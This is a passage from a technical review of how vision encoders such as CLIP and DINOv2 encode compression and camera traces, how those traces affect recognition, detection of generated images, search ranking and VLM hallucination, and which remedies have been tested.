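Here $n$ is the number of images and $k$ is the number of classes or of settings, whichever is smaller. For example, suppose a dataset has 100 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, and 60 of the cat pictures and 40 of the dog pictures have JPEG quality 75, while the rest have quality 95. Each of the four counts is then 10 away from the expected 50, so $\chi^2 = 4 \times 100/50 = 8$ and $V = \sqrt{8/200} = 0.2$.

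Stojnić and colleagues measured a V of 0.047 for ImageNet-1k and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k. They call these values low and hard to interpret, and rely only on the comparison between them. Part of each value is due to chance, because V tends to be above zero in any finite dataset. With the plain formula, unrelated labels would give about 0.028 for ImageNet-1k (1.28 million images in 1,000 classes) and 0.039 for ImageNet-21k (14.2 million images in some 21,800 classes). Correcting for chance leaves roughly 0.038 for ImageNet-1k and 0.054 for ImageNet-21k, so ImageNet-21k still has the stronger association.

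Encoders trained on ImageNet-21k were also more sensitive in all four architectures the group compared. This fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, since ImageNet-21k has eleven times as many images and over twenty times as many classes, and either difference could affect sensitivity.

### Setting the correlation by hand

The controlled experiment removes that problem by using the same photographs throughout. Stojnić and colleagues defined 22 JPEG labels by combining eleven quality levels from 75 to 95 with either full or reduced colour resolution. They gave each ImageNet-1k class one of these labels at random, so about 45 classes share each label. Then they re-saved every training image, using its class's label with probability $p$ and a random label otherwise. They trained a ResNet50 from scratch on each of seven versions of the dataset, with $p$ ranging from 0 to 100%.

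In this design, V equals $p$, so re-saving 5% of the images according to class would produce an association about as strong as ImageNet-1k's natural value of 0.047.

Even at $p = 100\%$, the JPEG label can't identify a class, because 45 classes share it. But two similar dog breeds have different labels about 95% of the time, so a network that detects compression can usually tell them apart without learning anything about their fur.

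The results changed with $p$ as follows:

- A linear probe for the JPEG label was close to chance at $p = 0$ and became more accurate as $p$ rose.
- Accuracy at recognising the subjects of ordinary test images hardly changed under weak correlations, then fell increasingly under strong ones.
- On test images re-saved with the same pairing of classes and labels as in training, recognition accuracy went up instead.
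- Distraction, the gap between pos-same and neg-same accuracy, also grew.

The clearest evidence of a shortcut is that the network does better on test images whose trace agrees with the class and worse on those whose trace doesn't. In a plot of the features of two classes at $p = 100\%$, the classes were almost completely mixed, and the points were separated by compression instead.

The JPEG probe also did worse on the network trained at $p = 0$ than on one trained on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as a sign that ImageNet's natural correlations have an effect. This comparison is less secure than those between different values of $p$, because re-saving also gave every class an even spread of 22 settings, which the original lacks. The overall mix of settings is roughly the same at every value of $p$.

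In another version, Stojnić and colleagues gave fixed labels to only a fraction of the classes, and every image in those classes followed the label for its class. At the same percentage, this seemed to make networks more sensitive than the first design did, and they suggest that fully correlated classes have a stronger effect. A simpler explanation is that the same percentage gives a stronger overall correlation in this version, as measured by Cramér's V. Here V is about the square root of the fraction, so correlating a quarter of the classes gives a V of 0.5, while $p = 25\%$ in the first design gives 0.25.

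### Traces that nobody manipulated

Probes for resizing, camera make and aperture also became more accurate as $p$ rose, even though only the JPEG settings were correlated with the classes. The group found a similar pattern when they correlated resizing, instead of compression, with the classes, and when they trained Vision Transformers instead of a ResNet50.

Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the network learns to use low-level traces in general. The traces may also overlap physically. Compression, resizing and a camera's built-in sharpening all change the fine pattern of neighbouring pixels, so a feature that responds to one of them will often respond to the others. If either explanation is right, reducing one trace could reduce several. However, the group cites earlier work in which reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others.

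### Camera settings and captions

CLIP learned from captions rather than classes, so the group ran a second experiment on Re-LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images. About 40 million of its images come with camera data. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and treated each combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and ISO speed as one camera label. They then drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each:

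| Subset | Images chosen for each camera label | V |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | equal numbers from each of its topics | 0.166 |
| Baseline | a random sample | 0.255 |
| Stronger | only its 40 most frequent topics | 0.396 |

They trained a ResNet50 with CLIP's loss on each subset. The stronger correlation consistently led to more distraction, and the weaker one tended to lead to less. The model trained on the subset with the weaker correlation recognized subjects best, and the one trained on the subset with the stronger correlation recognized them worst. The probes' accuracy didn't clearly follow the correlation.

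Stojnić and colleagues regard distraction as the more important measure, but it could have risen here even if the trace did not grow. In the similarity model from the previous section, a bonus for matching traces changes the nearest neighbour only if it exceeds the difference in content similarity. These differences are smaller in an encoder that separates subjects less well, so the same bonus changes the nearest neighbour more often. The encoder trained on the stronger subset did separate subjects less well. A trace that had not grown would also explain the unclear probe results. The JPEG experiment is more convincing because the probes also became more accurate.

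These encoders also trained on far less data than CLIP and in much smaller batches. They used 6.4 million images in batches of 320, about a sixtieth of CLIP's data and a hundredth of its batch size. The experiment makes it plausible that training on captions can lead an encoder to use camera traces, but it doesn't show how much of CLIP's sensitivity arose this way.

### Where in the network the traces fade

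A ResNet50 processes an image in five blocks, and Stojnić and colleagues trained probes on the output of each. In every network they tested, the probes could easily read the traces after two blocks and more easily after three. In the deeper blocks, probe accuracy fell for the network trained on the original ImageNet but kept rising for the one trained with strong JPEG correlations. The same happened with resizing, which they had not manipulated. So the early blocks encode the traces in every network tested, and the training data influence whether the later blocks suppress them.

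If Vision Transformers behave like this ResNet50, features from their earlier layers may contain stronger traces than those from the final layers. This could matter for VLMs that use features from several encoder depths, such as Qwen3-VL. No published study appears to have tested whether Vision Transformers behave this way.

### Augmentation during training

Ramos and colleagues suspected that CLIP-style encoders keep traces because their training lacks heavy image augmentation. They tested this by training a CLIP-style encoder on YFCC15M, a set of captioned images, with and without colour jitter (random changes in brightness, contrast and colour), random blur and random conversion to greyscale. The augmentations made the probes much less accurate on compression, sharpening and resizing, and greatly reduced the effect of these traces on recognition. Camera traces also became weaker, but less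 consistently.

Augmentation probably helps by making the trace unreliable. If football pictures are sometimes blurred and sometimes grey during training, their fine pixel pattern no longer reliably accompanies the word "football". Greyscale conversion also removes differences in colour resolution, one of the two JPEG settings in these experiments.

Missing augmentation can't be the whole explanation, since SigLIP trains without heavy augmentation and still encodes less of this information than other contrastive encoders. Ramos and colleagues also corrected their camera test to mask each picture after cropping instead of before. In the corrected results, self-supervised encoders, which train with heavy augmentation, are the most accurate on some camera attributes. This weakens the case that augmentation explains why encoder families differ on camera traces, but not the case that it explains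 their differences on compression.

Stojnić and colleagues repeated the test with a ResNet50 on the original ImageNet. They started with RandAugment, a standard set of random image changes, and removing any one of these changes usually made the network more sensitive. Adding blur reduced the effect of processing traces but changed the effect of camera traces little. Adding colour jitter, blur and greyscale together reduced both effects considerably.

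### A corrective layer after a frozen encoder

Augmentation requires training the encoder again. The group's other remedy leaves the encoder frozen and adds a linear layer $f$, which turns each feature vector into a new one of the same length. A linear classifier $h$ tries to predict the JPEG label from the new vector. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep $f$ fixed and train $h$ to predict the JPEG label.
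2. Keep $h$ fixed and train $f$ to make that prediction fail.

Each step lasts ten epochs, and the cycle runs ten times. In the second step, $f$ minimises a loss with three terms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
L ={}& -\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i \log s(y_i, x_i) \\
&-\frac{\beta}{N^2}\sum_{\substack{i\neq j\\ m_i=m_j}} \log\bigl(1-s(y_i, y_j)\bigr) \\
&+\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\bigl(u \,\|\, h(y_i)\bigr)
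\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_i$ is the encoder's vector for image $i$, $y_i = f(x_i)$ is the new vector, $m_i$ is the image's JPEG label, and $u$ gives every label the same probability. The similarity of two vectors is $s(a,b) = \sigma(a \cdot b/\tau)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the new vector close to the original. The second pushes apart the vectors of images with the same JPEG label, which counteracts the extra similarity that a shared trace gives them. The third is smallest when $h$ assigns equal probability to every label, which is equivalent to random guessing.

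Stojnić and colleagues applied this layer to CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and several other encoders. It consistently reduced sensitivity to traces, including those not caused by JPEG compression, while recognition stayed about the same or improved slightly. They also compared the two remedies directly on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet-1k. The first three rows of the table give probe accuracy in per cent, with chance in the last column. The distraction rows are in percentage points.

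| Measure | Neither | Augmentation | Linear layer | Both | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG probe | 37.3 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 24.7 | 16.7 |
| Resizing probe | 63.4 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 46.9 | 33.3 |
| Camera make probe | 23.8 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 11.1 |
| Recognition accuracy | 78.2 | 77.3 | 77.2 | 76.5 | |
| Distraction, JPEG | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | |
| Distraction, resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 | |
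| Distraction, camera | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 | |

Each remedy lowers recognition accuracy by about one point, and the two together lower it by 1.7. The combination removes nearly all of the distraction from JPEG compression, but the JPEG probe's accuracy remains clearly above chance. The trace is still encoded, but it hardly affects which images count as similar.

A linear layer, such as a linear projector, may also hide a trace without erasing it, because the trace remains recoverable if the layer's matrix is invertible. The fall in probe accuracy therefore means the layer either removed some directions completely or shrank them so much that a probe with ordinary training misses them. In the second case, a later component could enlarge them again.

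### Unfamiliar images

If encoders rely on traces, reducing that reliance should help most on images unlike the training data, because the learned correlations no longer hold there. Stojnić and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C (images with added noise, blur, weather effects and compression), ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch. The linear layer improved accuracy in many cases, with the largest gains for the most sensitive encoders, which were the contrastive ones and the supervised ConvNeXt. For less sensitive encoders such as DINOv2, the layer sometimes lowered accuracy.

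Augmentation raised the ResNet50's accuracy from 44.2 to 45.0% on ImageNet-C, from 34.5 to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4 to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. These gains are harder to attribute to weaker traces, because training on greyscale images also directly prepares the model for black-and-white sketches. The linear layer is better evidence because its training used photographs that differed only in compression.

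### What happens inside a VLM

No published study appears to have put an encoder with either remedy into a VLM and counted the objects the VLM invents. The linear layer would be easier to try. Jing and colleagues point out that replacing a VLM's encoder requires new rounds of feature alignment and instruction tuning. A linear layer that keeps features close to the originals could instead go in front of an existing projector. It would need training on patch vectors, because Stojnić and colleagues used one vector per image. Retraining the projector afterwards could undo the effect, since LLaVA-1.5's projector also begins with a linear layer, which could scale the shrunken directions back up.

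The nearest equivalent, *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, tests much heavier compression. Qwen2.5-VL's POPE score fell from 86.21 on uncompressed images to 49.92 on JPEG images. Fine-tuning on compressed images raised it to 79.40, so missing detail didn't cause most of the loss. The researchers then trained an adapted encoder to produce the same features for a compressed image as the original encoder produces for the uncompressed one. This raised POPE scores on JPEG images by an average of 12.6 points for the 3B model.

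That is good evidence that changes in an encoder's features can cause wrong answers about objects, and that retraining the encoder can prevent many of them. It doesn't show that the model invented fewer objects, because the scores don't separate invented objects from missed ones. If the score of 49.92 is an F1, the model must have missed at least half of the objects present, unless it did worse than chance. The adapted encoder normally receives information about how each image was compressed. Without it, the average gain was nearly as large, but performance could drop at higher bitrates, where compression is milder and closer to the subtle traces discussed here.

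Encoders that resist small pixel changes do not automatically make better VLMs. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built LLaVA models with encoders trained on adversarial images, which contain tiny changes chosen to cause errors. The table shows the percentage drop in caption score from the lightest to the heaviest JPEG compression tested. It also shows POPE accuracy on normal images.

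| Encoder | Drop under compression | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 10.7 | 87.1 |
| FARE | 7.7 | 80.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 7.1 | 78.3 |
| AdvXL-G | 2.2 | 83.2 |

CLIP loses the most under compression and has the best POPE score. *Robust CLIP* (2024) reports a similar trade-off for FARE encoders in LLaVA-1.5. Average POPE F1 was 84.5 with the original CLIP, 80.8 after mild adversarial training and 76.3 after stronger training. These encoders probably lose useful detail along with their sensitivity. With AdvXL-G, LLaVA's caption score on undamaged COCO images was 110.4, compared with 126.5 for CLIP. They also don't resist every low-level change. Fog cut the caption score by 84% with FARE but only 14% with CLIP. Neither study probed for compression or camera traces, so we can't tell from these results what removing only those traces would do.

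Another approach alters the image when the model answers. *RITUAL* (Woo, Jang and colleagues, 2024) combined a VLM's predictions for an image and a randomly transformed copy. On POPE's random split, this raised LLaVA-1.5's precision from 82.9 to 89.2% and its recall from 86.1 to 88.4%, so the model invented fewer objects. The transformations included flips, rotations, crops, blur and colour jitter. When Woo and colleagues tested them one at a time on MME's questions about whether an object exists, colour jitter gave no gain, while blur and a horizontal flip each raised the score from 190 to 195 points, a difference of one question out of 60. A flip leaves most compression traces in place, so these results don't suggest that weaker traces caused the improvement.

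Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, did change the training of VLMs using pairs of images that differ only in tiny pixel changes. They altered each photograph just enough to make the model answer wrongly, then trained the model to match the text to the original and not to the altered copy. Since both show the same objects, this teaches the model to react to the altered pixels, whereas Stojnić and colleagues' layer suppresses such differences. Accuracy on POPE's adversarial split rose for all three models, but precision and recall reveal different changes in the two kinds of error, given here as percentages of all questions:

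| Model | Accuracy | Absent object, "yes" | Present object, "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 77.9 → 84.1 | 17.6 → 11.2 | 4.5 → 4.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 70.0 → 77.1 | 19.5 → 8.3 | 10.5 → 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.4 → 87.7 | 2.5 → 4.9 | 11.1 → 7.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy improved even though it invented nearly twice as many objects, so any test of Stojnić and colleagues' remedies in a VLM would have to report invented objects separately from accuracy.

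Xu and colleagues also found that replacing LLaVA-1.5's encoder with a SigLIP model raised its average POPE accuracy from 84.2% to 86.4%. SigLIP encodes weaker traces than CLIP, but the researchers chose this version because it is a stronger encoder overall, which is enough to explain the improvement.

Some hallucinations may remain even after the encoder's output is cleaned. *NoLan* (2026) examined POPE questions on which LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated and found that the model's CLIP encoder, tested alone, could detect with high accuracy whether the object was present. The encoder's features support the right answer to those questions, so removing a trace would help only if it was interfering with how the language model uses those features.

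## What encoders register about generated images

Image generators also leave marks in their output, and two lines of research suggest that image encoders register them. Detection studies have found that a frozen encoder's features can separate generated images from photographs, and studies of image search have found that some search models rank generated images above matching photographs. In both cases, the generated images may also differ from the photographs in other ways, such as file format, size or style, so the generator's marks are only one possible explanation.

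### Detecting fakes with a frozen encoder

In 2023, detectors of generated images were usually networks trained on real images and the output of one generator. Ojha, Li and Lee showed how such a network fails on other generators in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023). After training on images from ProGAN, an older type of generator, the network classified 99.6% of real images correctly but recognised only about 3% of the images from a latent diffusion model as fake. It had learned to detect traces specific to ProGAN and labelled images without them as real.

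One test used CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder without any further training. Each new image was given the label of its nearest neighbours among the encoder's vectors for 360,000 real images and 360,000 ProGAN images. This method correctly labelled 82 to 84% of images in tests on diffusion and autoregressive generators, none of which were in the reference set. A linear classifier on the same vectors reached about 82%, while networks trained as detectors reached 53 to 58%. Encoders trained only on ImageNet showed no clear separation between real and fake images.

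The file formats of the images may explain at least part of the result more simply than a general signature of synthetic origin in CLIP's features. The result could suggest such a signature because CLIP dates from 2021, before diffusion images became common online, and was not trained to detect fakes.

### JPEG photographs and PNG fakes

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, examined six datasets for detecting generated images, including the one that Ojha and colleagues used. In all six, most or all of the real images have been JPEG-compressed, while the generated ones are stored as PNG, a lossless format. A detector can therefore score well by recognising JPEG compression.

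To test whether detectors do this, Grommelt and colleagues compressed generated images, and the detectors classified many more of them as real. Compression may also erase a generator's traces, so they then compressed previously uncompressed photographs of faces, which have no such traces. A detector trained on Midjourney images classified 80.5% of the photographs as real before compression, 94.8% at JPEG quality 95, and 100% at quality 60. Image size had a similar influence. When they removed both biases from the training data, accuracy on images from unfamiliar generators rose by more than 11 points, so the detectors had been relying on compression and size when better cues were available.

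A frozen encoder has the same weakness as those trained detectors if its features contain compression traces, as CLIP's do. In the set-up of Ojha and colleagues, a real test image usually shares a JPEG history with the real reference images but not with the fake ones. This is the pos-same arrangement from the compression experiments, in which matching traces make the right answer more likely.

Later test sets are designed to avoid the problem. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), for example, uses one test set where both real and generated images are in raw format, and another where the generated images have about the same JPEG quality as the real ones.

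*Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of format directly. The study took 7,200 real and generated images from 24 test sets and made four versions of each: unprocessed, JPEG, WebP (another compressed format), and a simulation of repeated reposting on social media. Choosing one version for the real images and one for the fakes gives 16 pairings. The table shows AUC, the percentage chance that a random fake gets a higher "fake" score than a random real image, so guessing gives 50. The format gap is the average change in AUC when the real and generated images swap versions.

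| Detector | Mean AUC | Worst pairing | Format gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR, based on neighbouring pixels | 48.6 | 13.2 | 35.7 |
| Linear classifier on CLIP (Ojha and colleagues) | 49.7 | 34.6 | 14.9 |
| Linear classifier on DINOv3 | 92.1 | 88.6 | 3.0 |

The CLIP classifier's AUC averages only about 55% on the 24 test sets in their original formats, mainly because it does badly on recent generators and on images collected from the web. File format also clearly affects its results. The DINOv3 classifier's results are much stronger evidence that encoders register synthetic origin. It still reaches 88.6% under the least favourable format pairing, so file format can't account for most of its success.

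### Are compression-sensitive encoders better detectors?

Stojnić and colleagues propose that CLIP detects generated images well partly because it is sensitive to low-level traces in general. They tested this by applying the nearest-neighbour method of Ojha and colleagues to the networks from their controlled JPEG experiment. The network trained on the original ImageNet averaged 57.3% accuracy, not far above chance. Networks trained with strong correlations between JPEG settings and classes did better overall, though not on every generator. Accuracy on images from CRN, an older generator, rose from 57.3 to 64.7% when half the training images followed their class's JPEG setting. Accuracy on DALL-E images stayed between 57.4 and 57.5%.

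The format confound makes this result hard to interpret. If the real test images are JPEGs and the fakes are not, a network trained to detect JPEG settings has an advantage even if it registers nothing about generators. Repeating the comparison with every reference and test image saved at the same settings would show how much of the improvement remains.

Results for other encoders also fit the proposal poorly. DINOv2 is among the encoders least sensitive to compression, yet it detected fakes slightly better than CLIP in *Simplicity Prevails* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026). Linear classifiers trained on the same data averaged 85.2% accuracy with DINOv2 and 81.7% with CLIP on GenImage, a standard test set. Sensitivity to compression may help detection, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

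Stojnić and colleagues also asked whether generated images carry traces like those left by compression. They trained a network on Stable Diffusion images of the ImageNet classes, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. The network should have had little reason to encode traces in these images unless the traces correlated with the images' subjects. The first two rows of the table give probe accuracy in per cent, and the last two give distraction in percentage points.

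| Measure | Trained on ImageNet photographs | Trained on Stable Diffusion images | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG probe | 37.3 | 29.9 | 16.7 |
| Resizing probe | 63.4 | 61.6 | 33.3 |
| Distraction, JPEG | 2.7 | 2.0 | |
| Distraction, resizing | 4.2 | 6.1 | |

The network trained on generated images is about as sensitive as the one trained on photographs. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion reproduces both the traces in its training photographs and their correlation with the subject. It plausibly reproduces the traces, since Grommelt and colleagues cite earlier evidence that diffusion models trained on JPEGs imitate JPEG artefacts.

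The JPEG-like artefacts in generated images are less certain to correlate with the subject. Training on only one compression setting does not teach a network to ignore compression. In the earlier experiment where the JPEG probe performed close to chance, every class had appeared in 22 compression settings, which teaches a network to ignore them. Measuring the artefacts in each class of generated images would show whether the correlation exists.

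### What newer encoders respond to

Classifiers built on frozen encoders have become much better at detecting generated images since 2023. Zhou and colleagues trained linear classifiers on photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, then tested them on four collections from social media and other websites. The classifiers averaged 94.0% accuracy with DINOv3, 89.9% with the Perception Encoder and 61.7% with CLIP.

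Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to training data. Recent web collections contain many generated images, often captioned as such. When the researchers compared generated images with a list of words, the Perception Encoder and MetaCLIP 2 usually matched them to "AI generated", while the 2021 CLIP mostly chose content words such as "portrait". SigLIP 2, whose training data date from 2022, also tended not to match them to "AI generated". Yet a linear classifier on SigLIP 2's features reached 94.5% on GenImage, so an encoder can carry information about an image's origin without linking it to words.

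Zhou and colleagues compared the usual version of DINOv3, which learns without captions, with one trained only on satellite images. The usual version's classifier recognised 89.5% of the fakes in one web collection, while the satellite version's recognised only 12.1%. The satellite version had seen neither generated images nor ordinary photographs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing generated images. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have no fully controlled test of their explanation.

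It is also unclear how much of what these classifiers detect is non-semantic. Generated images often have visible peculiarities, such as a glossy style or badly formed hands. Zhou and colleagues tested the classifiers on images degraded so heavily that low-level traces should be gone. The classifier that used MetaCLIP 2 was still right 81 to 94% of the time, depending on the generator.

Another of their tests passes real photographs through the encoder and decoder of a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion. These models work on a compressed representation of the image, which the decoder turns into pixels at the end. The reconstructed photograph looks nearly the same as the original, but its pixels contain the decoder's marks. The classifiers on four recent image encoders flagged at most 17% of these reconstructions as fake, and usually under 8%. A detector trained on reconstructions flagged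 68% to nearly 100%.

So the classifiers respond to something in fully generated images that the decoder alone doesn't produce. The features may still contain the decoder's trace. The classifiers were trained on fully generated images, which differ from photographs in many other ways, but a probe trained on photographs and their reconstructions might find the trace.

### Compression has no name in the embedding

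Xu, Zhou and colleagues built a detector from words alone. Encoders like CLIP place images and texts in the same space, so the difference between two text vectors gives a direction along which one can score an image:

$$w = f_T(\text{“an AI-generated image”}) - f_T(\text{“a real image”}), \qquad s(x) = z(x)\cdot w$$

Here $f_T$ is the text encoder and $z(x)$ is the vector of image $x$. This score had an average AUC of 95.7% on the 24 test sets with the Perception Encoder and 55.7% with CLIP ViT-L/14. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) uses the same idea to set the starting weights of a linear classifier.

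The direction reflects visible style as well as origin. MoE-ViE is another recent encoder with a matching text encoder. In it, real paintings, illustrations, 3D renders, screenshots and document pages scored as more "AI-generated" than real photographs, by 0.8 to 3.6 standard deviations.

Compressed and uncompressed images were almost perfectly separable in MoE-ViE's image vectors. But when Xu, Zhou and colleagues tried to separate them with text directions built from the names of formats, the AUC for JPEG compression at three quality levels was between 40 and 51%, no better than guessing. Captions rarely mention a file's compression, so an encoder has little opportunity to learn which words describe it.

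A trace can affect how well an image matches a text about something else, even if the trace has no name. Xu, Zhou and colleagues saved 80 photographs in 133 combinations of size and format and measured each version's score for "AI-generated". The scores typically shifted by 0.9 standard deviations relative to a reference version. If compression could shift an image towards the word "fork" in the same way, it could contribute to a model reporting a fork that isn't there. However, they measured the effect only for "AI-generated", and some of the shift may come from detail lost in the smaller versions.

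### Search models that prefer generated images

A detector shows that an encoder's features contain information about an image's origin. Search rankings can show whether that information also changes how a model scores the image's content. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Invisible Relevance Bias* by using captions to search a mix of photographs and their generated counterparts.

The photographs came from Flickr30k and COCO, which have five human captions for each picture. GPT-3.5 merged the five captions into one description, and Stable Diffusion XL generated several images from it. The generated image closest to the photograph, as measured by an OpenCLIP encoder, was kept.

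Five people then compared each photograph with its generated counterpart and judged which was more relevant to the caption. For Flickr30k, they chose the photograph in 46.25% of cases and the generated image in 13.75%, and called the two equal in 40%. The figures for COCO were similar. A search model whose rankings matched their judgments would therefore rank the photographs somewhat higher.

To measure a model's preference, the researchers scored its results twice, once counting only the photograph as the right answer and once counting only the generated image:

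$$\text{Relative }\Delta = \frac{2\,(M_{\text{real}} - M_{\text{AI}})}{M_{\text{real}} + M_{\text{AI}}} \times 100\%$$

$M$ can be any measure of search quality. Relative Δ runs from −200, if the model finds only generated images, to 200, if it finds only photographs. The table shows the percentage of Flickr30k searches in which each model put the right photograph or its generated counterpart first. It also shows Relative Δ on both datasets for NDCG@1, which depends only on the first result.

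| Model | Photograph first | Generated image first | Relative Δ, Flickr30k | Relative Δ, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 8.9 | 61.3 | −148.85 | −72.81 |
| NAAF | 21.9 | 27.8 | −23.57 | −1.13 |
| VSE | 26.4 | 32.0 | −17.81 | −13.53 |
| ALIGN | 35.8 | 41.6 | −14.60 | −12.41 |
| ViLT | 28.6 | 32.7 | −13.38 | −11.51 |
| BEIT-3 | 39.8 | 39.8 | −0.72 | 0.62 |

FLAVA ranked the generated image first about seven times as often as the photograph, while BEIT-3 ranked the two first almost equally often. Both models encode images and texts separately and were trained on large collections of image–text pairs, so neither feature explains the difference. Whatever the generated images have in common affects some search models much more than others.

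Xu, Deng and colleagues conclude that the generated images contain invisible information that raises their scores. However, they generated each image from the same captions they later used as search queries. Such an image tends to show little beyond what the captions mention, while a photograph also contains things the captions leave out. An encoder might therefore score the generated image as a closer match, even if people prefer the photograph for its accurate details.

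The researchers argue against such an explanation because models do about equally well when they search only photographs or only generated images. But a score bonus shared by all generated images would not change their ranking in a search among them alone, whether it came from an invisible trace or from simpler composition.

Training can strengthen the preference. VSE ranked generated images higher as Xu, Deng and colleagues replaced more of its training photographs with generated ones. Research on text search also points to training as a cause. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) argues that surface features can help predict which passages are marked as relevant in the training data, and that search models learn to rely on these features in a way that favours machine-written text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense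 Retrieval* (2026) also examines how fine-tuning affects this preference. If images work similarly, the bias comes from features that a model learned to score highly, and a generated image can benefit without having a unique fingerprint.

### Adding the bias to photographs

To find the source of the preference, Xu, Deng and colleagues trained a "debiased" version of VSE. Whenever a generated image scored higher than its photograph for the same caption, an extra loss term could penalise the difference. They then compared the two versions of the encoder. If $r$ is the original vector of a generated image and $r^d$ is its vector in the debiased model, the change is

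$$p = r^d - r$$

These changes formed a tight cluster in a two-dimensional plot even though the images showed very different things. The researchers reasoned that if $p$ removes the extra information from a generated image, then $-p$ should represent that information, so they added $-p$ to the vectors of photographs in the original model. On Flickr30k, Relative Δ for NDCG@1 went from −10.35 to +17.85, which means the model now favoured the photographs without any further training. The effect was weaker for the share of searches with the right image among the first five, where Relative Δ only rose from −4.06 to −1.17.

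They regard this as proof that $-p$ is an important cause of the bias. But much of the effect follows from how they obtained $p$. VSE scores an image by the dot product of its vector with the caption's vector $t$, so

$$t \cdot r^d = t \cdot r + t \cdot p, \qquad t \cdot (r_{\text{photo}} - p) = t \cdot r_{\text{photo}} - t \cdot p$$

The debiasing lowered the scores of generated images, which means that $t \cdot p$ is typically negative. If $p$ is similar for all images, adding $-p$ to any image will therefore tend to raise its score, whatever $p$ represents.

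Suppose a caption has the vector (0.8, 0.6), its photograph has (0.7, 0.4) and the generated image has (0.7, 0.5). The photograph scores 0.80 and the generated image 0.86. Debiasing moves the generated image to (0.7, 0.3), so $p$ is (0, −0.2) and the score falls to 0.74. Adding $-p$ to the photograph in the original model gives (0.7, 0.6) and a score of 0.92, above the generated image's 0.86. The calculation would be the same whether the second number represented a generator's fingerprint, a plain background, or a direction that most caption vectors share.

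The size of the reversal is equally uninformative, because it depends on how strongly the debiased model is trained. Xu, Deng and colleagues moved that model's Relative Δ on Flickr30k from −1.4 to +129.2 by changing how often they applied the penalty.

The debiased model ranked photographs far above generated images even on COCO, which it was not trained on, so it must have learned to tell them apart. This is evidence that VSE can encode some difference between them, though the difference could be one of format, style or composition.

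### The same test on videos

Gao, Pang and colleagues found a similar but less consistent preference in video search. The table shows their corrected version of Relative Δ, computed from how often the right video ranked first. Negative values mean the model favoured generated videos.

| Source of the generated videos | ALPRO | Frozen in Time | InternVideo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX, from text | −53.0 | −83.9 | −34.9 |
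| OpenSora, from text | −35.4 | −64.9 | +34.7 |
| OpenSora, from text and a frame | −74.3 | −58.5 | +62.0 |
| OpenSora, from text and half the video | −64.1 | −67.9 | +45.9 |

InternVideo favoured the real videos in three of the four cases. The direction of the preference also depends on the measure. For the OpenSora videos made from text, the average rank of the right video gives the opposite sign from the other measure for all three models (+38.3, +23.1 and −71.3). A fixed bonus for every generated video should push both measures the same way, so a single shared signature is not enough to explain these results.

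They also repeated the vector test with $+p$ instead of $-p$. Adding $p$ to real videos moved InternVideo's score for the first result from −20.5 to +17.1. Their formula computes $p$ from real videos, which the debiasing had trained the model to rank higher, so adding the same change to real videos should raise their rank almost automatically. If the formula is a misprint and $p$ came from generated videos, the result contradicts the theory, because $+p$ should then have lowered the real videos' scores.

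A comparison vector, $p_{\text{random}}$, had a smaller effect than $p$. Its name refers to videos with their frames in random order. The vector itself isn't random, so the comparison doesn't test whether the direction of $p$ is special.

### Which control would tell?

Even a truly random vector would be too weak a control for the image experiment. A random direction is about equally likely to raise or lower a caption's score, whereas training selected $p$ because it lowers scores. For a fairer control, one could take pairs of similar photographs, label one of each pair "generated" at random, train a model in the same way to lower the scores of the labelled ones, and compute a new $p$ from them. If adding the reverse of this $p$ to other photographs raised their rankings just as much, the original test would not show anything specific to generators.

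To test whether FLAVA prefers generated images because of a trace in their pixels, one would have to add that trace to photographs without changing their content. The reconstructions that Zhou and colleagues used come close to this. One would pass each photograph through Stable Diffusion XL's encoder and decoder, save the original and the reconstruction in the same format, and put both in the search collection. If FLAVA ranked the reconstructions higher, their composition couldn't be the reason. If it ranked both equally, the decoder's trace probably wouldn't be the cause of its preference.

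The same reconstructions would suit the hallucination experiments that use synthetic copies of photographs. Apart from small losses of detail, a reconstruction shows the same objects as the original, so the original labels would still apply. If a VLM hallucinated more objects in the reconstructions than in the originals, missing or added objects could not explain the increase.

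## Tracing hallucinated objects to particular image tokens

Other researchers have started from an object that a VLM invented and looked for the image tokens that led to it. Huang and colleagues concluded that many hallucinations begin in the image encoder, and they built SHIELD to correct the encoder's output without retraining. They argue that the encoder overemphasises common visual patterns, represents common objects that aren't there, and is easily disrupted by tiny changes to pixels. These problems extend well beyond compression or camera traces.

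### Large tokens, noise images and tiny perturbations

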